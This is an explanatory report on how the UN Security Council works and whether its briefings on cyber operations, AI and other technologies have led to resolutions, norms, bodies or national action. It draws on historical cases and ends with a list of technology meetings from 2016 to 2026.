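# What UN Security Council briefings on emerging technologies have changed

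## How the Security Council works and what it can adopt

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, and in that field it can impose obligations on all 193 member states. Since 2016 it has held more than two dozen meetings on cyber operations, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. Executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a meeting can lead to anything from a legally binding order to no written outcome, depending largely on who has to agree.

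### Members, votes and the presidency

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives the Council 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly elects the other ten, five each year, for two-year terms, and a departing member cannot stand again immediately. UN News' *Five countries elected to serve on UN Security Council* (2025) lists the elected members for 2026. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia serve until the end of 2027, and Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia until the end of 2026. An elected member therefore has two years to secure agreement on a slow-moving subject such as technology.

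Each member has one vote. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain, which the Council does not count as a veto. Counts of vetoes understate their effect because sponsors sometimes never formally table a draft that they expect a permanent member to block. Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council, calls this a "hidden" veto in *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019). It usually leaves no public record, so voting records alone will miss some of the proposals that a briefing may have prompted.

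Procedural questions also need nine votes, but the veto does not apply to them. By settled practice, the choice of speakers is procedural, and members settle disagreements about a meeting's agenda by a procedural vote. If nine members want the Council to hear about AI, a permanent member cannot prevent it, but can veto any resolution on the subject. The Council can therefore hold many meetings on a subject without adopting a resolution.

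The presidency rotates monthly in English alphabetical order. Each state holds it every 15 months, so an elected member has one or two turns in its term. The president chairs the meetings and plans the month's programme with the other members' agreement. Mandate renewals and regular reports fill much of the calendar, and the presiding state adds what diplomats call signature events, on subjects it cares about. According to Malta's account of its presidency, the *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2024), the Council held 30 formal meetings in April 2024. Two were Malta's signature events, one on children cut off from humanitarian aid and the other on young people and security in the Mediterranean.

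Technology depends on this kind of initiative more than most subjects do. It has no agenda item of its own and no reporting cycle, as Security Council Report points out in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). The Council returns to a peacekeeping mission when its mandate runs out, whoever holds the presidency, but it returns to technology when a member raises it. France appears to have been that member before the September 2026 meeting, since Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) described AI as a UN priority with French backing.

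### Meeting formats

The Charter and the Council's rules of procedure contain little about formats, and members have invented several as they needed them. The table lists the formats from most to least formal.

| Format | Who speaks | Setting | Can it end in a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Council members, other UN members on request, often invited speakers | Formal, public, with a record | Yes, on the day or later |
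| Briefing | Invited speakers, then Council members | Formal, public, with a record | Yes, though the Council usually adopts texts at a separate meeting |
| Informal interactive dialogue | Council members and invited participants | Closed, no record | No |
| "Any other business" | Council members, sometimes UN officials | Closed consultations, no record | No formal decision, but members can agree on a press statement |
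| Arria-formula meeting | Anyone the convening member invites | Informal, open or closed | No |

In ordinary use "briefing" also means any Council meeting at which members hear speakers on a subject, whatever its format.

The Council can take action at any public meeting, according to its current guide to working methods, the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), but most votes take place at meetings that the programme lists as an "adoption". Under the same note, members may wait until after an open debate to adopt a text, so that it can include points the speakers raised. The lack of a text on the day of a debate is therefore weak evidence that the debate had no effect.

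Informal interactive dialogues began in February 2009, when the African Union and the Arab League wanted to discuss the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. Some Council members objected to a formal meeting, so the compromise was a conversation in a conference room. Any member can also raise a concern in the Council's closed consultations under "any other business", which the Council now calls "other matters", ideally with a day's notice. This slot suits a sudden incident, such as a cyberattack, that is not on the month's programme.

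The Arria-formula meeting is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador. In March 1992 a Franciscan priest from Bosnia wanted to tell the Council what he had seen of the war, but no existing format allowed a private briefing by someone who was neither a diplomat nor a UN official. Arria invited his colleagues to meet the priest over coffee in the delegates' lounge. Any Council member can call such a meeting without the others' agreement, and members who object can stay away. By Security Council Report's count, nearly two-thirds of the Council's thematic meetings on technology from 2016 to 2025 took this form, so most of them could not themselves have produced a Council text.

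The technology meetings could still have helped to prepare a resolution. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* gives two examples from other fields. An Arria-formula meeting in January 2019 on the financing of terrorism helped to prepare an open debate that March, at which the Council adopted resolution 2462. Poland held an Arria-formula meeting in December 2018 on people with disabilities in armed conflict, as a first step towards resolution 2475, which followed six months later, in June 2019. A search for the effects of technology meetings therefore has to extend well past their dates.

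### What the Council can adopt

The strongest text the Council can adopt is a resolution under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace. The Council uses these resolutions to impose sanctions and authorise force. Under Article 25, all UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, even those made when they had no seat on it. Whether a particular paragraph is binding depends largely on its verb. States must comply with what the Council "decides", while "calls upon" signals a recommendation, and a single resolution often contains both. In a 1971 case about South Africa's presence in Namibia, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, similarly said that determining whether a resolution is binding requires examining its wording, the discussions behind it and the Charter provisions the Council invoked.

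Other resolutions need the same nine votes and no veto. They mostly make recommendations, such as urging the parties to a dispute to negotiate under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. A party to a dispute must abstain from voting on Chapter VI resolutions, so on paper a permanent member could not veto one about a cyberattack if it was a party to the dispute. In practice, states have largely stopped following this rule. Security Council Report found that the last abstention on this ground was in 1960, and when Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft on Ukraine in 2014, the Council did not discuss the rule.

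The Council can also adopt a presidential statement, which the president normally reads out at a formal meeting. There is no vote, but all 15 members must agree, or at least not object before a deadline. The statement is a formal Council decision and is normally not binding, though the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Glossary* notes that it can be. A press statement needs the same consent from all 15 members but is not a Council decision. The UN publishes it as a press release, often soon after a terrorist attack or similar event.

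Press statements and presidential statements are weaker than resolutions but not necessarily easier to get. A single elected member can block a press statement but not a resolution that has nine votes and no veto. A permanent member with reservations can let a resolution pass by abstaining, whereas a presidential statement requires it to accept the whole text, though occasionally a member has done so and then dissociated itself after the reading. When the Council issues nothing after a technology meeting, outsiders may not be able to tell whether members were broadly indifferent or a single member objected.

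A Council member, known as the penholder, also has to draft the text. On most subjects the penholder is France, the United Kingdom or the United States. According to Security Council Report, these three usually agree on a text among themselves and then negotiate with China and Russia, and the elected members see it late, often close to the adoption date. The Council's 2024 note affirms that any member may be a penholder. But the elected members, who convened many of the cyber meetings, have had the least practice in turning a discussion into an agreed text.

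A statement by some of the Security Council's members is not a Council product, even if it reads like one. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, joined by France, Denmark and Greece, issued a statement on AI and international security. It committed those four members to keep following the subject, but not the other 11. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thought its careful language reflected the division among states over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

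### How the Charter applies to new technology

Three articles of the Charter matter most for technology. Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to friction between states, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. The Council has used this power, usually without citing it, to set up inquiries, including a joint mechanism created with the chemical weapons watchdog in 2015 to identify who was involved in chemical attacks in Syria. An inquiry into who carried out a cyberattack would be similar, though the evidence would be harder to collect.

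Under Article 39 the Council determines whether a situation threatens the peace, has already broken it or amounts to aggression. If it finds that one of these applies, it can use the measures in the rest of Chapter VII. Article 41 covers measures short of force, which in practice means sanctions such as asset freezes, travel bans and embargoes. Its list of examples, written in 1945, includes cutting off postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication", and some lawyers take those last words to cover digital networks. Article 42, on military force, is harder to apply to digital measures because it refers to action by air, sea or land forces. Whether it also allows the Council to authorise a cyber operation is disputed.

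None of these articles depends on a particular weapon or machine, which is what lawyers mean by calling the Charter technology-neutral. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". The Council considers how an event affects international peace, and over the decades it has come to treat terrorism and civil wars as threats. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, though the outbreak involved no weapon and no attack by one state on another. In its 2020 resolution on COVID-19 it went less far, calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase close to the wording of Article 34.

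If an epidemic can qualify as a threat to the peace under Article 39, so can a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, or an AI system that helps a group build a biological weapon. After making that finding, the Council could freeze the assets of those responsible or forbid states to supply them with certain chips or software. This would not require amending the Charter, and the Council's sanctions already restrict technology for nuclear and missile programmes. The obstacle is that the finding is a political judgement with no fixed standard of proof, and the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, can each veto it.

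### The General Assembly and the separate weapons treaty

Every UN member has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly, and no state has a veto. Recommendations on international peace and security need two-thirds of those present and voting; a simple majority is enough for most other questions. Assembly resolutions are recommendations and are not legally binding, except on the UN's budget and internal affairs. The Assembly must also refer any question that requires "action" to the Security Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks.

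Disarmament is the area in which the Assembly can do the most. Its First Committee, which includes all member states, debates weapons and international security every year and prepares resolutions for the full Assembly. The Assembly can also commission studies and set up bodies to carry them out. At its request, the Secretary-General convened a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of 15 government nominees, to study threats to information security in 2004 and 2005. Other negotiating bodies are open to every member state. This work can continue for years, whereas a Council presidency lasts one month.

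Article 26 of the UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments. In 1947 the Council set up a commission to propose reductions in conventional weapons. The Soviet Union walked out in 1950 over who should represent China, and the Council dissolved the commission in 1952. According to Security Council Report, the Council has had no substantive part in regulating armaments under Article 26 since then.

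At the September 2026 meeting, Amodei suggested, among other things, an agreement to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The General Assembly could recommend such a prohibition over the objections of any great power, but no state would have to follow it. The Council could require every state to enact it, provided none of the five permanent members voted against it. States could also write a treaty, which would bind only those that joined.

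The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty of that kind, and neither the Council nor the Assembly controls it. Its member states host the main talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. These states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which is unrelated to the Assembly's groups of the same name on cyber operations.

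A Council briefing on technology could have contributed to an output from any of these bodies, or to a national law or policy. Which of these came about because of the briefings?

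## How to tell whether a briefing caused a change

Four kinds of change might follow a Council briefing, and each leaves different evidence. One is a Council product, meaning a resolution, a presidential statement or a press statement. A new paragraph on technology in a resolution about one country counts as a smaller change, but a draft that never reached a vote does not count.

A norm is an agreed standard of conduct for states, voluntary unless a treaty or binding decision makes it law. States create a norm when they agree on its wording. If the Council repeats a standard that the General Assembly has already endorsed, the norm gains support but is not new.

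A standing or expert body, such as a Council committee or a Group of Governmental Experts, has a mandate, members and a timetable. It counts as a change as soon as states set it up, even if its members never agree on anything.

National action is what a government does with its own laws, money or forces. A speech in New York does not count, even if it contains firm promises. Changes in company behavior are closest to national action, since the Council can bind a company only through governments.

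One decision can cause several of these changes. Resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors, set a binding rule, created a committee and required every state to pass laws. The rule took effect at once, but the laws took many years, so it makes sense to date and judge each change separately.

Briefings can also cause a weaker kind of change, in what diplomats know about a subject or treat as the Council's business. Security Council Report thinks the technology meetings "helped familiarise Council members with the subject matter". That is plausible, and it could matter when a member has to decide whether to block a draft. But it is hard to verify, because no document records when an ambassador began to see ransomware as a security problem, and the people who organised a meeting have reason to call it useful. Any effect may also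 be short-lived, because elected members soon leave the Council.

Speeches are poor evidence of learning because governments usually prepare them in advance. LSE's *Promises to Keep* (2016), about that year's open debate on women, peace and security, describes the debate as a tightly scripted and well-rehearsed performance. It also argues that the performance sets the limits of what the Council discusses under that heading, which would be a real effect but hard to detect. The best available signs are probably indirect, such as members raising a subject unprompted at meetings about something else, or a state dropping its objection to discussing it.

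### Four tests of cause

A change that followed a briefing may have had other causes. Four tests help to tell: timing, text, mechanism and counterfactual.

The timing test is whether the change came after the meeting. It can rule out a meeting as the cause, for example when negotiations on a text had finished before anyone spoke, but passing it is only weak evidence that the meeting caused the change. Security Council Report counted 23 thematic Council meetings on technology from late 2016 to the end of 2025, or roughly one every five months, so almost anything that happened in the field during those years came within months of a meeting.

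Under the text test, the document that made the change, or the people who founded a new body, must refer to the meeting. This is stronger evidence, but the test can produce both false positives and false negatives. UN texts recall earlier documents partly out of courtesy, and drafters may leave out a meeting to keep the support of a state that disliked it.

The mechanism test requires a traceable link between the meeting and the change. For example, the convening state might circulate a draft afterwards, or the Council might ask the Secretary-General for a report and then act on it. According to the International Peace Institute's *Lessons from E10 Engagement* (2022), an elected member that wants to affect a thematic issue needs expertise, credibility and a campaign plan with a realistic outcome in mind. Without such a plan, it is harder to see how a meeting would lead to change. The speeches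 may also provide a link, though a less visible one. The political scientist Scherzinger, who studied how the Council reaches unanimity, argues that public debates work as signals as well as justifications after the fact.

The counterfactual test matters most. A briefing passes it if the change would probably not have happened, or would have come later, without the meeting. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but one can check whether a draft was already circulating, whether another forum was about to act anyway, and whether similar subjects moved as fast without a meeting. Bringing a change forward counts as an effect, and with a fast-moving technology, two years could matter a lot. Evidence from the text and mechanism tests helps inform this judgement, which will usually be a probability.

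The main difficulty is selection. States call meetings on subjects that are already gaining attention, so a subject that the Council discusses in March might well have produced a resolution or a national law by December without the meeting. Such changes would therefore tend to follow briefings even if the briefings had no effect.

Finke, in *Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council*, assumes that Council presidents schedule what matters to them and avoid using scarce meeting time on drafts that are heading for a veto. He then tests the presidency's influence, using members' Council speeches from 1995 to 2020 to estimate how close each state's position was to the president's. States closer to the president were more likely to support resolutions on acute security threats, but Finke found no such effect for resolutions that need long-term planning, such as those on peacekeeping.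 Technology looks more like the long-term group, which is a reason for caution about how much a one-month presidency can achieve. However, the study concerns votes on drafts that states had already tabled, and a presidency might still prompt someone to write a draft.

The rotation of the presidency partly gets around the selection problem. The presidency rotates in English alphabetical order, so the month in which an interested state takes the chair is unrelated to the progress of AI or the frequency of cyberattacks. If new texts and bodies regularly appeared soon after those months and rarely at other times, that would be good evidence of an effect. But there are too few technology meetings, and the delays vary too much, for this statistical test to work, so we have to rely on case histories.

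### Five subjects outside technology

The Council has taken up several subjects that once seemed as far from its usual work as AI does now. The table shows how long five of them took to reach a vote on a resolution.

| Subject | First dedicated debate | Vote on a thematic resolution | Time between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 10 January 2000 | 17 July 2000 (resolution 1308) | 6 months | Adopted unanimously |
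| Women, peace and security | 24–25 October 2000 | 31 October 2000 (resolution 1325) | 1 week | Adopted unanimously |
| Small arms | 24 September 1999 | 26 September 2013 (resolution 2117) | 14 years | Adopted 14–0, Russia abstaining |
| Weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors | 22 April 2004 | 28 April 2004 (resolution 1540) | 6 days | Adopted unanimously |
| Climate change | 17 April 2007 | 13 December 2021 (draft) | 14 years 8 months | Vetoed by Russia, 12–2, China abstaining |

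The most influential meetings are not the ones with the shortest gaps between briefing and change. There is good evidence that the Council's January meeting on HIV/AIDS led to a resolution that July. Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador, used his country's presidency to call what the US government's International Information Programs described as the first meeting on a health issue in the Council's history. The preamble of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308* (2000) recalls that meeting by date and title. It also mentions a later report, which, according to the Council's record of the July session, was a note by UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, on action taken "as a follow-up" to the January meeting. The meeting therefore passes the timing, text and mechanism tests. The counterfactual also supports its influence, since the Council had never dealt with a disease before and it is hard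 to see who else would have brought it a resolution that summer.

The practical results were narrower. Resolution 1308 asked the Secretary-General to expand HIV prevention training for peacekeepers and encouraged states to offer their troops testing and counselling. HIV advisers later worked in the larger UN missions. The big changes in the epidemic came from cheaper drugs and new money, much of it through the Global Fund, set up in 2002. Those had many causes besides the Council's debate. Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, said in January 2001 that the Council now regarded AIDS as among its "core business", but he was speaking at a tribute to Holbrooke and may have overstated the change. Still, when the Council took up Ebola in 2014, debating a disease was no longer new.

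Resolution 1325, which called for a larger role for women in peace processes, came a week after its debate, but the debate did little to produce it. Women's organisations had campaigned for it for months, and Namibia, which held the Council presidency that October, had hosted a UN seminar in May that issued the Windhoek Declaration. The resolution's preamble cites that declaration and the commitments of the 1995 Beijing women's conference. *The Security Council and Norm Consumption* (True-Frost, 2013) uses the path to resolution 1325 as a case study of the Council taking up norms that others have developed. On this account, the October debate mainly set a deadline for the text, which has some value in diplomacy but much less than the idea or the draft.

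Resolution 1325 itself had more visible effects. UN member states were invited to write national action plans in 2002 and again in 2004. The study *Women, Peace and Security* analyses the 11 plans that governments adopted between June 2005 and October 2008, so even with two invitations the first plans came nearly five years after the resolution. There were 42 by 2014, according to *Women in Peace and Security through UNSR 1325* (Miller, Pournik and Swaine, 2014), and more than 100 countries have since adopted one. These plans easily pass the text test, since governments wrote them to carry out the resolution. Many have little funding and weak arrangements for checking progress, so a count of plans overstates what changed.

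Change came much more slowly on small arms. The Netherlands convened the Council's first debate on them in 1999, and the Council had adopted six presidential statements by 2007. PeaceWomen's *Security Council Open Debate on Small Arms and Light Weapons, September 2013* (2013) notes that the September 2013 session, chaired by Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, was the first formal meeting on the subject in five years. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts First-ever Resolution Dedicated to Question of Small Arms* (2013) records that ministers at the session reminded governments of their duty to comply with arms embargoes. Resolution 2117, adopted there, urged states to consider joining the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly had adopted that April. The treaty and an interested presidency explain the resolution's timing far better than a debate 14 years earlier, though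 the presidential statements gave the drafters agreed language to work from.

The first resolution did not settle the argument either. The next one, in May 2015, passed with nine votes, the minimum required, and six abstentions, according to UN News' *Adopting resolution, Security Council urges broader global cooperation to tackle illicit transfer*.

Small arms also show how easily the timing test can mislead. On 22 October 1999, four weeks after the Dutch debate, the Council gave a new peacekeeping mission in Sierra Leone the task of helping to disarm fighters. The warring parties had already agreed on disarmament in a peace deal that July, and the Council would almost certainly have supported it without the debate. Arms embargoes also predate the debate; Security Council Report cites one from June 1998. States adopted the UN's main programme against the illicit trade in small arms at a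 conference in July 2001, but the General Assembly had decided to hold the conference in December 1998, before the debate. The programme encouraged the Council to consider disarmament provisions in peacekeeping mandates, so in this case the Assembly influenced the Council.

The pressure for resolution 1540 came from events and from the United States. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, writes that proliferation to non-state actors was not on the international agenda before the attacks of September 2001, even though the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had used nerve agents in 1995. President George W. Bush called for a resolution in September 2003, and the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network in early 2004 made the case more urgent. The permanent members had negotiated the draft for months before the open debate on 22 April. States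 outside the Council could comment on the draft, but the debate did not put the subject on the agenda and could at most have affected the wording.

Resolution 1540 has the best record of national action of the five. It required states to adopt laws but only called on them to report on those laws, within six months. In March 2022 the 1540 Committee, the Council body that oversees the resolution, told the Council that Mozambique's first report had brought the number of states reporting to 185 of 193. Reaching that total took nearly 18 years, and the committee received no new first reports in a later reporting period.

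The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* found that states had taken more legally binding measures since 2011, especially to prohibit activities by non-state actors, but that full implementation remained a long-term task. States would have passed some of these laws anyway, because the chemical and biological weapons treaties already required similar ones. But the resolution probably accounts for a good part of the increase, since it also applied to states outside those treaties.

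Follow-up by the committee and its experts helped. They reviewed country reports and matched states that needed help with those offering it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Work in Progress* (2014). The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* examines this history for lessons on norms in cyberspace, and some have proposed a similar resolution for AI.

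Climate change is the one failure among the five, at least as measured by thematic resolutions. The United Kingdom called the first debate in 2007. In 2020 Germany shelved a draft resolution after the United States made clear it would oppose it, an example of the hidden veto. Ireland and Niger tried again in 2021. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) describes their text as relatively modest and focused on improving UN analysis of how climate change affects stability in places already on the Council's agenda. Security Council Report's *S/2021/990* (2021) records 113 co-sponsors. Russia vetoed the draft, ending what Peltz (2021), in *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*, called a years-long effort.

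De Coning and Krampe, in *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, saw the draft's main purpose as symbolic: to put the subject firmly on the agenda, as resolution 1325 had done for women, peace and security. Much of its practical content was already appearing elsewhere. The Council issued a presidential statement on climate in 2011. A 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad region recognised that climate change was contributing to instability there, and similar wording followed for other countries. UN agencies set up a joint team on climate and security in 2018. Counting only thematic resolutions would imply that 14 years of debates changed nothing, which seems too harsh. But droughts and land disputes would have brought the subject into some country resolutions even if the United Kingdom had never called its debate.

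### Research on the effects of thematic action

Political scientists have tested the effects of thematic resolutions more often than those of the meetings that preceded them. Resolution 1325 has received some of the closest attention, partly because researchers can check whether negotiators followed its call to adopt a "gender perspective" in peace agreements. Bell (2015), in *Text and Context*, examined about 1,168 agreements from around 102 conflicts between 1990 and the start of 2015. The share that mentioned women rose from 11% before the resolution to 27% after it. Among agreements that the UN signed, the share rose from 14% to 38%.

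If the resolution worked partly through UN officials at the negotiating table, the rise should be larger in agreements the UN signed. It was larger in percentage points (24, against 16 for all agreements). The proportional rises were nearly the same, though, to about 2.7 and 2.5 times the earlier level. Attitudes to women's rights were changing in these years anyway, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that trend from the effect of the resolution. Bell writes that the increase came "apparently partly" under the influence of the Council's resolutions. O'Rourke and Bell summarise an earlier study of 585 agreements in *UN Security Council 1325 and peace negotiations and agreements*. That study found that the resolution's impact was mixed.

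An agreement can also mention women without changing anyone's life. Bell found that the agreements with the fullest provisions for women were often heavily international ones that had little real agreement between the warring parties and tended to go unimplemented. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *Involving Women in Peace Deals Reduces Chance of a Conflict Restarting*, Secretary-General António Guterres said after 25 years that gender provisions had become more common, but criticised the continued lack of women in peace negotiations.

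There is somewhat better evidence that thematic commitments affect the Council's own decisions. In *UN peace operations and protection of civilians*, Hultman (2013) analysed all internal armed conflicts from 1989 to 2006 and found that the UN was more likely to send a peace operation where violence against civilians was high. This pattern appeared mainly after 1999, the year the Council adopted its first thematic resolution on protecting civilians and first gave a mission an explicit mandate to do so. Such conflicts were also more likely to get operations with robust mandates. Hultman concludes that the Council's commitment to protecting civilians was more than rhetoric. The study cannot show that thematic debates caused the shift, since the failures in Rwanda and Srebrenica in the mid-1990s had also pushed governments towards protecting civilians, probably more strongly than the debates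 did.

Research on whether states and armed groups obey the Council has concentrated on demands that particular parties do particular things. For example, the International Peace Institute (2010) presented a large quantitative study of compliance with Council decisions on civil wars. An open debate on AI places no demands on anyone, so there is no compliance to measure.

Follow-up seems to matter more than the initial debate. Thompson (2026), in *Statement by Shamala Kandiah Thompson, Executive Director, Security Council Report*, points to the Council's work on children in armed conflict, which has annual reports, a public list of offenders, a monitoring system and a working group. She says these tools contributed to the release of more than 220,000 children by armed forces and groups over three decades. The figure is the total number of releases, not an estimate of how many the Council caused.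 She also says that a gap between commitments and reality can persist in the protection of civilians despite extensive rules. She concludes that monitoring does not guarantee implementation, but that implementation is hard to assess without it.

### Delays, success rates and the choice of cases

Four of the five subjects eventually got a thematic resolution, after six days to 14 years, but only the HIV/AIDS meeting passes all four tests with some confidence. The small arms debate may have helped lead to a later resolution, the debate on women, peace and security mostly set a deadline for one, and resolution 1540 would have passed with or without its open debate. The climate change meetings were followed by scattered changes that are hard to trace to any one meeting. A fair reading is one clear success in five, with perhaps two partial ones.

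National action came later and less often. It is well documented for two of the five, resolutions 1325 and 1540. Both asked governments to do something specific, and UN bodies repeatedly followed up. The first national plans on women, peace and security came almost five years after resolution 1325, and some governments took nearly 18 years to send a first report under resolution 1540. A technology briefing from 2023 or later could therefore have effects on national policy that nobody can see yet. The longer those effects take to appear, the harder it is to prove that the briefing caused them, because other possible causes accumulate.

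Even these modest rates are probably too high for an ordinary briefing. People remember resolutions 1325 and 1540 because they led to something, and climate change because it failed in public, with a recorded veto. Most meetings that lead nowhere leave only a transcript. On the website that updates their book *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, Sievers and Daws count 19 thematic or other non-country items among the 45 that the Council considered in 2015, and 14 open debates on them. At that pace, a decade would bring about 140 such debates. Many return to established subjects, so not all would be attempts to start something new, but the five cases here are clearly a small sample that makes briefings look more effective than they are.

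The three unanimous resolutions date from 2000 and 2004, when the permanent members agreed more often than they do now. Thompson notes that it was once relatively unusual for a thematic resolution to lack the support of all members, but resolutions now increasingly pass with abstentions. Anyone using these cases as base rates for AI should therefore treat them as an upper limit.

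## The meetings on cyber operations, AI and other technologies, 2016 to 2026

The Council held at least 28 thematic meetings on technology between November 2016 and November 2026. The annex to Security Council Report's March 2026 study lists the 23 held up to September 2025: nine formal meetings, 13 Arria-formula meetings and one informal interactive dialogue. At least five more followed in 2026, four of them formal. The table lists all 28 and names only the lead conveners.

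| Date | Subject | Format | Convened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Nov 2016 | Cybersecurity | Arria | Spain, Senegal |
| 8 July 2019 | Drones | Informal dialogue | Peru |
| 22 May 2020 | Cyber stability and conflict prevention | Arria | Estonia |
| 26 Aug 2020 | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Arria | Indonesia |
| 2 Oct 2020 | Digital technology and schooling in conflict | Arria | Belgium, China and seven others |
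| 17 May 2021 | Emerging technologies | Arria | China |
| 29 June 2021 | Peace and security in cyberspace | Open debate | Estonia |
| 18 Aug 2021 | Technology and peacekeeping | Open debate | India |
| 28 Oct 2021 | Hate speech on social media | Arria (closed) | Kenya |
| 20 Dec 2021 | Civilian harm from cyber operations | Arria (closed) | Estonia, UK |
| 23 May 2022 | Technology and security | Briefing | US |
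| 25 May 2023 | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Arria | Albania, US |
| 18 July 2023 | AI: opportunities and risks | Briefing | UK |
| 19 Dec 2023 | AI, hate speech and disinformation | Arria | Albania, UAE |
| 4 Apr 2024 | Evolving cyber threats | Arria | South Korea |
| 17 May 2024 | Science for peace and security | Arria | Switzerland |
| 20 June 2024 | Evolving threats in cyberspace | Open debate | South Korea |
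| 21 Oct 2024 | Scientific developments | Briefing | Switzerland |
| 8 Nov 2024 | Ransomware attacks on hospitals | Briefing | US |
| 19 Dec 2024 | AI | Briefing | US |
| 14 Jan 2025 | Commercial spyware | Arria | US |
| 4 Apr 2025 | Safe and trustworthy AI | Arria | Greece |
| 24–26 Sept 2025 | AI | Open debate | South Korea |
| 2 Mar 2026 | Children, technology and education in conflict | Briefing | US |
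| 2 Sept 2026 | AI | Informal dialogue | France (presiding) |
| 23 Sept 2026 | AI and international security | Briefing | France |
| 29 Oct 2026 | Emerging technologies and maritime security | Open debate | Greece |
| 24 Nov 2026 | Conflict resolution and rapid technological change | Open debate | Latvia |

The total is a minimum because it includes no Arria-formula meetings from 2026. It also depends on which meetings are counted. Security Council Report counts the 2020 meeting on schooling and the 2021 meeting on hate speech, but not the one Ukraine convened in March 2017 on "hybrid wars", in which cyber operations were one method among several. By the same logic, the table leaves out the counter-terrorism briefing of 11 September 2026, although Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) for that day predicted that the speakers would concentrate on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted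 platforms. A list limited to cyber operations and AI would have 17 entries, ten on cyber operations and seven on AI.

Arria-formula meetings make up 57% of the 23 meetings on the original list, slightly less than the "nearly two-thirds" given in the study's text. The share of formal meetings has since risen, from four of the 14 meetings before 2024 to nine of the 14 since then. The later share would be lower if any Arria-formula meetings from 2026 are missing from the count.

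### Cyber operations

The next meeting on cyber operations came three and a half years after Spain and Senegal's in 2016. Estonia, which had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, revived the subject when it joined the Council for 2020 and 2021. It held an Arria-formula meeting in May 2020 and helped Indonesia with another that August. In June 2021 it used its presidency to hold the Council's first open debate on cybersecurity.

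Speakers in June 2021 mostly repeated positions that states had already worked out in the General Assembly, for example that international law applies in cyberspace and that states should observe the agreed voluntary norms. According to Security Council Report, they gave comparatively little attention to what cyber threats meant for the Council's own work.

South Korea's open debate in June 2024 was more concrete. Speakers described cross-border incidents, interference in domestic politics, operations linked to armed conflicts, and ransomware, which locks a victim's data until someone pays. They also connected these threats to the Council's existing work, such as enforcing sanctions and running peace operations. Germany suggested that the Council could investigate cyber conflicts or help settle them. In a joint statement delivered by South Korea, 63 states and the European Union said they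 wanted the Council to complement the General Assembly's work.

The earlier debate is only one possible reason for this shift. By the summer of 2024, Russia had been using cyber operations alongside conventional war in Ukraine for more than two years, and criminal gangs had disrupted hospitals in several countries with cyberattacks. Any debate held that summer would probably have been more specific than one held in 2021.

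The same caution applies to the narrower meetings that followed the 2024 debate. The United States convened a briefing on ransomware against hospitals less than five months after the debate, and an Arria-formula meeting on commercial spyware two months after that. It would very likely have wanted both meetings anyway, because it had led an international initiative against ransomware since 2021 and had restricted its own agencies' use of commercial spyware in 2023. Still, the order of events is consistent with Security Council Report's view that broad debates help members identify issues for closer study.

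The Council held more meetings, but its members still disagreed about whether it should. At the 2024 debate, Russia opposed regular Council meetings on the subject, arguing that until states could reliably establish who was behind an attack, they would only trade unsubstantiated allegations. China said at the ransomware briefing that the issue was "highly specialized and technical" and should be discussed on other platforms.

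China was less reluctant about technology in general. In May 2021 it convened an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies with Kenya and Mexico. Umayam and Niederberger (2024) compare this meeting with India's open debate on technology for peacekeepers, held three months later. India's debate was narrower and more formal, and the Council adopted a presidential statement the same day. Switzerland's October 2024 briefing on scientific developments is the only other formal meeting in the table known to have produced a Council text on the day it was held.

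### Artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025

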